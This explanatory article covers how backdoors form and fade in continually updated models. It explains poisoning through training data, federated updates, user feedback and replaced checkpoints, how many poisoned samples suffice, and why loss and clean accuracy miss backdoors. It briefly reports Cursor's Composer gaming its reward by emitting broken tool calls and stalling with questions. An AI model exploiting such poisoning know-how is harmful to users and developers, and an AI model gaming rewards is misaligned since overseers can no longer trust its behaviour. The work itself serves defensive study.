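# How backdoors appear and fade in continually updated models, and what this means for detection

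## Backdoors in models that keep being updated

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a machine-learning model misbehave when its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally. The trigger can be a mark on an image, or a word or phrase. The attacker chooses it in advance and teaches the model to react to it, most often by secretly adding specially made examples to the training data. Research on such attacks against neural networks goes back to 2017.

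Most of that research takes the model as fixed once training ends. Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2023) objected in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* that developers rarely leave a deployed model unchanged, because the data it receives drift away from the data it was trained on. To show what happens without updates, they rotated images of handwritten digits by a further four degrees at each of 15 steps, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 99% to 46%. So developers keep training, and each round changes the model's weights, the numbers that store everything it has learned, including any backdoor. The backdoor gets stronger while the attacker's examples keep arriving and usually weakens after they stop, so a test that finds it one month may miss it the next.

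### A yellow square in the corner

An attacker can backdoor a ten-class image classifier by adding photographs of trucks, dogs and ships to its training set, each labelled "bird" and stamped with a trigger, such as a small yellow square in the lower right corner. Training examples made to teach the backdoor are called poisoned samples. Li and colleagues describe such an attack by a function that stamps the trigger on an input, a target label, and the fraction of the training data the attacker has altered. The number of poisoned samples can be small. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 documents were enough to backdoor language models of up to 13 billion parameters.

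Suppose we now test the model on 10,000 images, 1,000 of which show birds. It classifies 9,200 of the unaltered images correctly, so its clean accuracy is 92%. We then stamp the yellow square on the 9,000 images that don't show birds. The model labels 8,910 of them "bird", so the attack success rate (ASR) is 99%. We leave out the bird images because "bird" is the correct label for them.

Near-trigger accuracy is how often the model still behaves normally when the trigger is slightly wrong, such as when the square is green or in the wrong corner. If it is high, only the exact trigger activates the backdoor. If it is low, many similar patterns also activate it, so a defender is more likely to find one by chance.

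Clean accuracy does not reveal a backdoor. An ordinary test set doesn't contain the trigger, such as a yellow square, so a backdoored model with 92% clean accuracy looks like any other model with that accuracy. The trigger need not be an artificial mark. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) trained an image classifier to misclassify cars with certain natural features, such as a racing stripe, and a word predictor to finish certain sentences with a word of the attacker's choosing. A trigger phrase might also make a language model that writes code produce insecure code.

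### Four ways of updating, and who can reach each

Developers most often update a model by periodic fine-tuning, in which they train the current weights a little further on data gathered since the last update. Li and colleagues write F₀ for the initial model, trained on a dataset D₀, and Fᵢ for each later model, produced by training Fᵢ₋₁ on new data Dᵢ. An update is clean if Dᵢ contains no poisoned samples. Their attacker can only alter a fraction of the data in some of these datasets, and cannot see the weights or influence the training procedure. Poisoning D₀ puts the backdoor in the model before launch, and poisoning D₁ adds it in the first update. In one-shot poisoning, the attacker poisons a single dataset and all later updates are clean. In continuous poisoning, the attacker poisons many updates.

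Anyone whose text or images the developer collects could supply poisoned samples. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, that the language model DeepSeek R1 was trained on it, and that users could then exploit this text to bypass the model's safety guardrails. Their source is an account that the researcher co-wrote, so it is better evidence that this kind of poisoning is possible than of how reliably it works.

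Fine-tuning can also happen one example at a time. *Online AutoML* (Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang, 2026) studies network traffic classifiers that update on every incoming record. A poisoned record affects such a model immediately, and there is no batch to inspect beforehand. The paper's attacks flipped labels or added random noise, without a trigger, so its results measure damage to accuracy and provide little evidence about backdoors.

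Continual learning trains a model on a sequence of different tasks, such as classifying ten animal species and then ten vehicle types, while trying to preserve its earlier skills. The attacker supplies the data for one of the tasks. Many continual-learning methods store some old examples and mix them into later training. If a poisoned sample gets into that store, the model trains on it again during later tasks, even if their new data are clean. An operator who checked only the new data would then approve an update that was still training the backdoor into the model.

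In federated learning the training data stay on the participants' own devices. A central server sends the current model G to a random selection of participants, each of them trains it locally into a version Lᵢ, and each sends back the difference. The server averages the differences into the next model:

G_new = G + (η/n) · Σ(Lᵢ − G)

Here n is the total number of participants, the sum runs over those the server picked for the round, and η sets how far one round can move the model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe an attacker who controls a compromised participant's local data, local training, and final weights before submission, and who can change all of these from round to round. The attacker can't control the averaging or the other participants' training. In their word-prediction experiment with 80,000 participants, eight attackers with these powers achieved an ASR of 50%, while attackers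 who could only poison their local data needed 400 participants to do the same.

Many federated systems protect users' privacy with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the combined update. This makes malicious updates harder to detect, because the server cannot inspect individual contributions or trace them to their senders. Training also continues throughout deployment, so an attacker who misses one round can wait for another.

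Finally, a developer can delegate training steps to outside parties, who return new weights. Bagdasaryan and colleagues noted that crowd-sourced training frameworks accepted anyone running the learning software, modified or not, and did not verify that the training had been done correctly. If one contractor computes a whole step, there are no updates from honest participants to dilute its update. However, a contractor can declare which data it used, and someone else can then recompute the step and compare the results. Checking a single update this way is called an update audit. Secure aggregation rules out update audits of individual participants, because nobody else may see their data.

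### Systems that learn from their users now

Some commercial models are already updated in very short cycles. The code editor Cursor uses a model named Tab to suggest the programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day and was trained with reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that earns a high reward more likely. In Jain's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns zero, so the expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive exactly when its chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. Cursor's actual reward was more complicated but was also based on what users did. Rolling out a new checkpoint (a stored copy of the weights at one moment in training) and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. Jain called the approach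 unusual, since most other providers used static datasets or paid labellers and released a new model every few months.

By March 2026 Cursor had extended the method to Composer, its model for longer coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from user interactions, turns the users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the weights and tests the new checkpoint. If the tests show no significant regression, Cursor deploys the checkpoint, "as often as every five hours".

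Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, is a large-scale example of federated learning. Xu and Zhang (2025) report in *Synthetic and federated* that all its production language models trained on user data use federated learning with differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can influence the model. According to Google's *Learn how Gboard gets better*, phones take part only while charging, on Wi-Fi and idle, and they send what the model learned instead of the typed text. Xu and Zhang count dozens of new models launched this way but give no interval between updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that differential privacy also partly blunted their backdoor attack, but it reduced accuracy on the main task.

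### Feedback and the update pipeline as entry points

When a model is trained on user feedback, an attacker can influence its weights by using the product. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical travel assistant that learns from ratings which flight providers people like. A network of automated accounts gives five stars whenever the assistant picks a fraudulent provider and one star when it picks an honest one, until the assistant comes to prefer the fraudulent provider. In this scenario the bias is general, so ordinary customers would encounter it and complain. It would become a backdoor if the accounts rewarded the fraudulent choice only when the request contained a particular phrase.

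A rater has less power than someone who writes training examples, because the model produces the answers and the rater can only make an answer that has already appeared more or less likely. But honest users almost never type the trigger. A handful of hostile accounts would have little effect on ordinary requests, which draw millions of sincere reactions, but theirs may be the only reactions to requests with the trigger. It is unclear how much this advantage would matter in a working product. The cases in Zhang and colleagues' paper are illustrations, and neither of Cursor's two posts reports a backdoor.

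Jackson and colleagues report that feedback can teach a model things nobody intended. Composer calls external tools, for example to read a file, and the team at first discarded examples with an invalid tool call. The model learned to emit a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail, since this avoided the negative reward. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. The team caught this when monitoring showed that the share of responses with edits was falling, and changed the reward. A backdoor would barely have changed that share, because it alters behaviour on inputs that few people besides the attacker ever send. It would also pass the tests before each release, to the extent that they measure ordinary coding.

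Attackers can also plant a backdoor through the system that delivers updates. In one of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, an intruder takes over a data source for automated fine-tuning and adds examples that reward the model for skipping its safety filters when certain keywords appear. The system then deploys the new weights without anyone reviewing the change. In another, the intruder replaces a stored checkpoint in the model registry, the archive from which all servers fetch their copy. This requires no poisoned samples in the operator's data, and the backdoor appears at full strength immediately. It carries over and begins to fade like any other backdoor if the next update starts from the replaced copy, but disappears with the next release if that update starts from an untouched copy stored elsewhere.

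### Lifespan and the shape of the curve

A backdoor's lifespan is the number of clean updates after poisoning stops during which its ASR stays above a stated threshold. Papers also call it survivability, durability, persistence or absorption lifespan. Li and colleagues set the threshold at 50% and followed each model for 14 updates after the injection, so they could not record a lifespan longer than 14.

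The threshold matters a good deal. Suppose that a model's ASR develops as follows after the last poisoned sample (the numbers are invented):

| Clean updates | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR (%) | 99 | 96 | 91 | 84 | 73 | 61 | 52 | 44 | 35 | 27 | 21 | 16 |

The lifespan is two updates with a threshold of 90%, six with 50%, and ten with 20%. The most useful threshold depends on how many attempts the attacker has. An attacker with a single chance at a known moment needs a high ASR, but a lower one can be enough for an attacker who can try again. At an ASR of 20%, five attempts on different inputs have about a 67% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. Bagdasaryan and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the backdoor worked well for even one round.

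Backdoor lifespans are measured in updates, which can be hours or months apart. Ten updates take about two days at Composer's fastest pace, but two and a half years for a model updated every quarter. Updates also differ in size, so the same number of updates may involve different amounts of training.

The ASR of a typical backdoor rises, may plateau, and then falls. Continuous poisoning sustains the plateau. After one-shot poisoning, the ASR may peak and then decline without a plateau. Li and colleagues observed this decline on two image datasets with three kinds of trigger (a patch, a faint overlay and a slight warping of the image), while clean accuracy stayed level. A faded backdoor can return after a little new poisoning or with a changed trigger, which is known as reactivation, so a low ASR does not always mean the threat is over. A model that changes every five hours goes through more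 than 400 versions between quarterly inspections, and a backdoor could rise and fade entirely within that gap. Defenders therefore need to know what determines the speed of the rise, the length of the plateau and the speed of the fall, and when during this process they can detect the backdoor.

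## How a backdoor forms while poisoned samples arrive

### What a poisoned sample does to the weights

Training changes a model's weights in many small moves called gradient steps. In each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, computes the loss (a number for how wrong the model's answers are) and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If the batch contains a truck picture that has a yellow square and is labeled "bird", the step raises the model's "bird" score for that picture and lowers its "truck" score.

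The model can connect two things in the picture with "bird", the truck and the square. Ordinary pictures of trucks are labeled "truck", so training on them undoes most of the connection between trucks and "bird". But clean pictures don't contain the square, so almost nothing undoes its connection to "bird", and each further poisoned sample strengthens it.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, calculated this effect exactly for a very small model. It assigns a point x to one of two classes according to the sign of

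f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

Training determines w, β and c, and u is the direction the squared term responds to. The attacker takes a fraction π of the points in the positive class, moves each a distance α in a direction v (the trigger), and labels them negative. Training on these data tilts w away from v by an amount proportional to πα, so any point shifted along v gets a lower score. If u can adapt to the data, it also turns towards v. The squared term then detects the trigger, because it responds far more to a large shift along v than to the small random variation among clean points.

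The detector makes the attack much easier. An attacker who uses 100 times fewer poisoned samples needs a trigger 10 times stronger if the model can only tilt w, but only about 3.2 times stronger if the model can also build a detector. Neural networks trained on three standard image datasets showed the same ordering. The equations give the finished model for each amount of poison, so they don't describe how the weights change from one training step to the next.

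### Strength can build up before the ASR moves

A backdoor's strength is how far the trigger pushes the model's scores towards the attacker's answer. ASR measures only how often the push is large enough to change the answer. Suppose the attacker's answer is "bird", and "truck" normally beats it by five points on a picture of a truck. A backdoor that cuts this lead to two points has changed the model considerably, but the answer is still "truck", so the ASR is unaffected.

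In this invented example, each poisoned batch adds one point to the trigger's strength. The lead that the trigger has to overcome averages five points across pictures, with a standard deviation of one.

| Poisoned batches | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength (points) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| ASR (%) | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 2 | 16 | 50 | 84 | 98 | 99.9 |

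The backdoor's strength rises evenly throughout, but the ASR barely changes for three batches and then climbs from 2% to 98% over the next four. After that, more poison strengthens the backdoor with almost no effect on the ASR. Two backdoors with an ASR of 99.9% can therefore differ greatly in strength, and the stronger one must weaken more before its ASR drops.

Seddik and Seddik's model behaves in a similar way. When it can only tilt w, and the poisoned fraction is small, its ASR is

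ASR = Φ(−S + ((1 + 2S²)/S) · e/(e + 2)), with e = πα²T²

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, S measures how well separated the two classes are, and T measures the trigger's direction against the random variation in the data. For a fixed trigger, doubling the poisoned fraction doubles e. With S = 4, the ASR is about 1% at e = 0.5, 11% at e = 1, 55% at e = 2 and 93% at e = 4.

Experiments with language models show the same steep rise, with very uneven results in the middle. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports tests on LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original model unchanged. The mean ASR was 31% with 15 poisoned samples and above 90% with 23 or 24. With 22, some random selections of samples produced an effective backdoor and others didn't. One would expect this near a decision boundary, where a small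 difference in strength makes a large difference to the ASR.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) found a similar zone at much higher counts of poisoned samples. They fine-tuned a language model with 4 billion parameters 161 times, using different amounts of poisoned and clean data, to run a hidden extra command once the system date reached 2026. They counted a backdoor as installed if its ASR was at least 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned samples reached 90%, even when nearly half the data was poisoned, and installed backdoors became common from about 1,000. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on the random seed, which sets the random choices in training.

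Longer training can partly make up for less poisoned data. *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (2026) tracked backdoors with visual triggers as they passed from teacher models to student models. In all six teacher-student pairs, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed low at first and then rose rapidly, and the share of poisoned data needed for a high ASR generally fell as training went on. These results are consistent with backdoors strengthening gradually.

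### 250 documents at every model size

The finding about 250 documents mentioned earlier comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers pretrained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter and, in separate runs, the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data and ran every combination with three random seeds, which made 72 models.

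The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. To measure this effect, the researchers compared the perplexity of text the model generated with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens at each position. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed.

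The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. In the standard setting, the smallest model trained on about 12 billion tokens and the largest on about 260 billion, so poisoned tokens made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's data and 0.00016% of the largest's. The backdoor was about equally effective in both models, even though these shares differed by a factor of more than 20. It also became effective at a similar point in each run, after a similar number of poisoned documents.

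Souly and colleagues found this in fine-tuning too. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples had little effect on the attack success rate for a given number of poisoned samples.

Clean data probably fails to dilute the poison because clean text almost never contains the trigger, so it does little to undo the connection between the trigger and the attacker's output. A failed attack on a DNA model supports this. *Poisoning the Genome* (Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes attacks on GENERator, a model that reads DNA in blocks of six letters and predicts what follows. One trigger ended in a block that occurred about 31 million times in the training data, compared with roughly 27,000 poisoned samples. The model had learned what normally follows this block,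 and the poison hardly changed that. The probability of the first block of the attacker's sequence was 0.14% in a clean model and 0.21% in the poisoned one. Two triggers with rarer endings raised it above 99%.

A slightly longer version of the failed trigger worked in Evo 2, a model that reads DNA one letter at a time. So the very common block probably caused the failure, although three triggers in one model are limited evidence.

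The figure of 250 poisoned samples applies to one kind of backdoor under one kind of training. The adapters needed about 20 and the agent with the hidden command about 1,000, so a defender can't treat any of these numbers as a safe limit. Adding clean data is not a reliable protection either.

### Dense batches and later starting points

Souly and colleagues also studied how the arrangement of poisoned samples affects the backdoor's rise. They resumed training Pythia 6.9B, an open language model with published intermediate checkpoints, from its halfway point. This time the backdoor made the model switch from English to German after the trigger. They varied the density of poisoned samples within a poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and the frequency of poisoned batches (every batch, every second batch or every fifth batch).

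At a given density, the frequency of poisoned batches made little difference. The attack success rate (ASR) depended on how many poisoned samples the model had trained on, even with four clean batches between poisoned ones, so gaps that short evidently did not undo much of the poisoning. The attack needed more poisoned samples in total when the poisoned batches were denser.

Their explanation is that the model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data. Each batch held 1,024 samples, so about 1,000 poisoned samples were spread over ten batches at a density of 10% but only two at 50%. All samples in a batch contribute to one step computed from the same weights, and many similar samples push those weights in much the same direction. With ten batches, each step starts from weights that the previous step has already changed.

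Souly and colleagues left this hypothesis for future work. Their runs can't settle it, because with a fixed batch size and a fixed number of poisoned samples, a higher density always means fewer steps. An experiment could separate density from the number of steps by putting the same number of poisoned samples into batches of different sizes. The effect probably matters little for most real attacks, because a batch would rarely contain many poisoned samples.

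A further experiment tested whether a model becomes harder to poison as it trains on more clean data. The researchers started from Pythia checkpoints at 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches, out of 143,000 in the full run, and trained each on fully poisoned batches with the same step size. All three reached a strong ASR after about four batches. The number of batches was roughly the same with the step sizes Pythia's developers originally used, though results from the earliest checkpoint were noisier. Later clean training lowered the ASR only slowly.

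Four batches contain about 4,100 poisoned samples, many more than most attackers could place in a row. But an outside contractor who computes a whole training step could place that many. Four steps also fit easily into one fine-tuning update, so a developer who tests the model before and after that update would find no backdoor in the first test and a strong one in the second.

### Evenly spaced poison and poison that grows denser

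Two studies of biological models recorded the attack success rate (ASR) at many points while the amount of poison increased. In the DNA study, Koilakos and colleagues made poisoned samples more frequent as training went on. The backdoors did not clearly activate until poison made up about 0.35% of all the training data up to that point. For one trigger in a small version of Evo 2, the ASR then rose from 2% at a poisoned share of 0.35% to 14% at 0.42%, about 80% at 0.6% and 100% at 0.69%. The poisoned share and the amount of training increased together, so the 0.35% threshold may not hold at other stages of training.

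Fine-tuning a larger Evo 2 model, with a fixed share of poison in each run, gave a similarly steep curve. The ASR was 11.8% with 860 poisoned samples among 50,000 and 76% with 1,720.

The DNA study's pretraining curves all come from runs in which the poison grew denser as training went on. Koilakos, Provatas and colleagues (2026) compared this schedule with evenly spaced poison in *Poisoning the corpora of protein design systems during pre-training and retrieval*. They trained two types of protein model, ProGen2 and ProtGPT2, each with about 300 million parameters, to continue a protein with an attacker's sequence whenever a trigger appeared. They trained one model of each type for every combination of two triggers, three target sequences and two schedules, giving 24 poisoned models.

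In the even schedule, one training block in every hundred contained poison, which made 117,629 poisoned samples in total. The other schedule had about a tenth as many, 11,723. Its poison became steadily denser, and half of it arrived in the last 29% of training. The table gives the first checkpoints at which the ASR was above 50%, across the six combinations of trigger and target sequence.

| Model | Schedule | Poisoned samples so far | Tokens trained on | Share of the run |
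|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProGen2 | Even | About 5,000 | 0.5 billion | 4% |
| ProGen2 | Growing denser | 200–700 | 1.6–2.9 billion | 13–24% |
| ProtGPT2 | Even | 7,500–12,500 | 0.8–1.3 billion | 6–11% |
| ProtGPT2 | Growing denser | 700–1,000 | 2.9–3.5 billion | 24–29% |

The growing schedule needed far fewer poisoned samples, but its increasing density may not be the reason. Samples that arrive later can't influence an earlier checkpoint, so the unequal totals don't directly change the counts in the table, but they do mean that the models received poison at very different rates. When the ASR first exceeded 50%, poison made up 1% of all the blocks so far under the even schedule and less than 0.03% under the growing one.

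The two schedules also delivered the poison at different stages of training. Under the even schedule, the model had received thousands of poisoned samples before completing a twentieth of its training. It was still poor at predicting ordinary proteins, and much of that early poison may have had little effect. Under the growing schedule, most of the samples arrived when the model was better trained. Koilakos and colleagues point to this longer training and to the larger share of poison that came shortly before each checkpoint. Isolating the effect of the schedule would require runs with the same total dose that start from the same well-trained model.

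The comparison shows that the number of poisoned samples alone doesn't determine when a backdoor appears. The same type of model, with the same trigger and target sequence, needed about 5,000 samples in one case and a few hundred in another. The Pythia result is consistent with this if the stage of training matters mainly at the beginning, since even the earliest of those checkpoints was a quarter of the way through training. A deployed model has finished its initial training, so the lower counts are probably a better estimate of how many samples an attacker would need.

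The protein study also helps test whether the jump comes from a strict definition of success. Koilakos and colleagues counted an output as successful if at least 90% of it matched the attacker's sequence, position by position, and they also tried a threshold of 50%. The choice made almost no difference for ProGen2 under the even schedule. With either threshold, the ASR was at most 1% after about 3,000 poisoned samples and at least 74% after about 5,000. For ProtGPT2, the 50% threshold raised the ASR by as much as 25 percentage points at one checkpoint, but the ASR still climbed steeply between checkpoints.

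None of this proves that strength grew steadily while the ASR was near zero, because the curves would look the same if its growth had suddenly accelerated. Koilakos and colleagues measured the perplexity of the attacker's exact sequence after the trigger, which is close to a measure of strength. For the longest sequence, it was 17.3 in clean models and close to 1 in poisoned ones, so the poisoned models predicted the sequence almost with certainty. But these values come from the end of training. The same measurement at earlier checkpoints would show whether strength grew slowly while the ASR was near zero.

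### Whether ordinary metrics show the rise

Developers watch the training loss, but a small amount of poison hardly affects it. In Souly and colleagues' largest run, poison made up 0.00016% of the tokens. Even if the backdoor changed the loss on each of those tokens by 10 units, a very large change, the average loss over the run would move by only 0.000016. A batch full of poison would be easier to notice, because its loss would probably differ sharply from that of neighbouring batches.

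Training loss can be a poor indicator of backdoor strength even when there is much more poison. In one of Pallakonda and colleagues' settings, four models trained on the same data with different random seeds ended with training losses within 0.007 of each other, but their attack success rates (ASRs) ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

Clean accuracy is no better at revealing a backdoor as it forms. In Seddik and Seddik's model, a small fraction π of poisoned samples makes one class slightly easier to classify and the other slightly harder, and the two effects nearly cancel. The remaining change in clean accuracy is proportional to π², so cutting the poison to a tenth cuts the change to about a hundredth. Souly and colleagues tested a backdoored Pythia model on eight standard benchmarks, and every score was within one percentage point of the clean model's. In the protein study, perplexity on inputs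 without the trigger fell from about 15.5 to 12 during training in both clean and poisoned models. Near-trigger accuracy dipped in some of the Pythia runs, but a defender needs to know roughly what the trigger looks like to measure it.

Pallakonda and colleagues found that their backdoor stayed hidden on ordinary inputs mainly when clean samples were at least as numerous as poisoned ones. Of the 36 successfully backdoored models trained on such data, 31 ran the hidden command on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned samples were in the majority, only 7 of 27 did. The models learned from clean data when not to run the command, and with too little of it the backdoor began to appear in normal use. An attacker who controls only a small part of the data will not have this problem.

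## Why clean updates weaken a backdoor

Clean data do little to stop a backdoor from forming because they contain no trigger, but they can weaken one that already exists. Li and colleagues saw the ASR of all three of their triggers decline under clean updates. This is possible because the backdoor uses the same weights as everything else the model has learned.

### Shared weights and interfering gradients

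A neural network has no separate compartment for a backdoor. The weights that respond to a yellow square also respond to colours and edges in ordinary pictures, so an update computed from ordinary pictures changes the response to the square too. Let F be the "bird" score of a picture with the trigger, ∇F the sensitivity of that score to each weight, and g the gradient of the loss on a clean batch. A training step moves the weights by −ηg, where η is the step size, or learning rate. The score then changes by about

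ΔF ≈ −η ∇F·g = −η |∇F| |g| cos φ

Here φ is the angle between ∇F and g. When φ is 90°, the clean step does not affect the backdoor. At any other angle, the step raises or lowers the triggered score, which researchers call interference.

Interference tends to weaken a backdoor, although in principle it could just as easily strengthen it. One reason is that clean pictures contain fragments of the trigger. For example, a photograph of a yellow car may have a yellow patch near the lower right corner. The backdoor slightly raises that picture's "bird" score, and because the label is "car", the training step reduces the weights responsible for the error. Weight changes with unrelated causes also weaken the backdoor, and clean batches correct these changes only when they hurt clean accuracy.

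A model with only two weights shows what sets the speed. Suppose it computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is an ordinary feature, x₂ is the amount of the trigger's pattern in the input, and the correct answer is x₁. A clean model has w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, while a backdoored one has w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 5. If x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated in the clean data, a gradient step on half the average squared error multiplies w₂ by

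1 − η·E[x₂²]

E[x₂²] is the average squared amount of the trigger's pattern in clean inputs. If this average is zero, the factor is 1 and clean updates never weaken the backdoor. If it is small but positive, each step shrinks the backdoor by the same small fraction.

Drift in the data can speed this up. Backdoors faded sooner when Li and colleagues made the images change more from one update to the next. They suggest that a model that has to learn more new features also forgets old ones faster. The model makes larger errors on unfamiliar data, which increases g in the formula for ΔF. The new data may also contain fragments of the trigger that earlier data lacked. For example, a rotated digit has ink where there was none before.

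### Weight decay

Many training programs also shrink every weight slightly at each step, which is called weight decay. With a decay strength of λ, each step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ and then adds the usual gradient update. Training on clean data restores the weights used for ordinary pictures, but not those that serve only the trigger. In the two-weight model, the factor for w₂ becomes 1 − η(E[x₂²] + λ), so the backdoor fades even if the clean data contain no trace of the trigger.

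Weight decay alone may weaken a backdoor very slowly. Li and colleagues updated their classifiers with a learning rate (η) of 0.01, weight decay (λ) of 0.0005 and momentum of 0.9. Momentum carries each step over into later ones, which makes its total effect about ten times larger. If every update used all 25,000 colour images reserved for updates, in batches of 512, five passes through them would take 245 steps. Weight decay by itself would shrink the weights by about 1.2% per update and 16% over 14 updates. Interference therefore probably caused most of the backdoor's weakening in these experiments.

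Experiments on language models give more direct evidence. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) planted benchmark questions in a model's training data and measured how long the model kept its advantage on them. They calculated that weight decay multiplies the direct contribution of an old training step by (1 − ηλ) at every later step. When they continued training with four strengths of weight decay, stronger decay made the model forget faster, but in all four cases it forgot faster than the calculated product fell. It also forgot without weight decay.

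### The convergence theorem and its proof

Li and colleagues tried to prove that clean fine-tuning removes a backdoor. They describe the attacker's training run as minimising a mixed loss,

L_mix(θ) = α L_p(θ) + (1 − α) L_c(θ)

where θ stands for all the weights, α is the poisoned fraction of the data, L_p is the loss on poisoned samples and L_c the loss on clean ones. They assume that both losses are strongly convex. A strongly convex loss is shaped like a bowl that curves upwards in every direction by at least a fixed amount, here σ_p for the poison loss and σ_c for the clean loss. Such a bowl has exactly one lowest point. Call the lowest point of the mixed loss θ_mix and that of the clean loss θ*. Their first result, Lemma 4.2, limits the distance between the two:

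‖θ_mix − θ*‖ ≤ α‖∇L_p(θ*)‖ / (ασ_p + (1 − α)σ_c)

The proof starts at θ*, where the clean loss is flat. The slope of the mixed loss there therefore comes entirely from the poison and equals α∇L_p(θ*). The denominator is the minimum curvature of the mixed loss, so the lowest point of the mixed loss can't be farther from θ* than the size of the slope at θ* divided by this minimum curvature.

For a model with a single weight θ, a clean loss of θ²/2 and a poison loss of (θ − 10)²/2, the mixed loss is lowest at θ = 10α. Poisoning 1% of the data moves the weight from 0 to 0.1, and poisoning 10% moves it to 1. The lemma's bound gives the same numbers.

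Theorem 4.3 then covers the return journey. The developer starts at θ_mix and fine-tunes on clean data from the original distribution, with step size 1/(σ_c t) at step t. According to the theorem, the model comes within a distance ε of θ* after

αγ_p / (ε(ασ_p + (1 − α)σ_c))

steps, where γ_p limits how quickly the slope of the poison loss can change. By this count, more poison means more steps, and halving ε doubles them.

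The proof in the paper's appendix does not support this count. It relies on a lemma by Rakhlin, Shamir and Sridharan (2011), in *Making Gradient Descent Optimal for Strongly Convex Stochastic Optimization*, which limits the average squared distance from the lowest point after T steps:

E‖θ_T − θ*‖² ≤ 4G² / (σ_c² T)

G is a bound on the size of the gradients. Li and colleagues write the distance without the square and replace G with the smoothness of the clean loss, which limits changes in the gradient, not its size. With the square restored, 4G²/(σ_c²ε²) steps are enough, so halving ε quadruples this number.

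The last line of the proof has a similar problem, because it contains the slope of the poison loss at θ* where the theorem has γ_p. In the one-weight example, the slope is 10 and γ_p is 1, so the published formula gives a tenth of the count that the proof's last line implies.

The dependence on α disappears as well. To bring α into the result, the proof assumes that the poisoned model starts far from θ*. With the correct constant, the starting distance D would have to exceed G/σ_c. This is impossible, because the gradient at distance D is at least σ_c D in a bowl with curvature of at least σ_c, and G is at least as large as that gradient. The bound by Rakhlin and colleagues contains no starting distance, because the first steps under this schedule are so large that the starting point stops mattering. The amount of poison can affect the bound only indirectly, if a more distant start requires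 a larger G.

Even with these corrections, enough clean training in a bowl with one lowest point brings the model as close to θ* as we like, wherever it started. A weaker link between poison and training time also still holds if the developer uses a small constant step size. Ignoring batch noise, each step multiplies the model's distance from θ* by at most 1 − ησ_c, so reducing that distance from D to ε takes at most about ln(D/ε)/(ησ_c) steps. Doubling the starting distance adds a fixed ln 2/(ησ_c) steps to this bound rather than doubling it.

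A model close to θ* can also still have a backdoor. The ASR depends on how sensitive the triggered scores are to the remaining difference in the weights, and the theorem does not bound this sensitivity. If a backdoor needs only a tiny weight change, ε must be correspondingly tiny to rule it out.

Experiments with real networks only partly agree with the theory. The ASR fell under clean updates, as predicted. But when Li and colleagues increased the poisoned fraction, the backdoor's lifespan rose at first and then fell, eventually to zero, whereas their theorem predicts a steady increase. They suspect the mismatch arises because deep networks have more complicated losses.

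### Many solutions with the same clean loss

The theorem depends on strong convexity, which the loss of a large neural network doesn't have. The network has so many weights that many different settings fit the clean data equally well, and some of these include a backdoor. The two-weight model shows this if the clean data contain none of the trigger's pattern and there is no weight decay. Its clean loss then doesn't depend on w₂, so w₂ = 0 and w₂ = 5 fit the clean data equally well, and fine-tuning on that data leaves w₂ unchanged.

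Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, studied this situation in linear models that have infinitely many exact solutions for each task. Gradient descent that starts from the old weights ends at the nearest exact solution to the new task. If θ_clean is any solution to the new task, the result is

θ_new − θ_clean = P(θ_old − θ_clean)

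P is a projection that deletes the part of the difference that affects predictions on the new data and keeps the rest. Applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. If θ_clean is a solution without a backdoor, the first clean update deletes the part of the backdoor that overlaps with the clean data, and a second update on the same data deletes nothing more. Only data that vary in new directions can weaken the rest of the backdoor.

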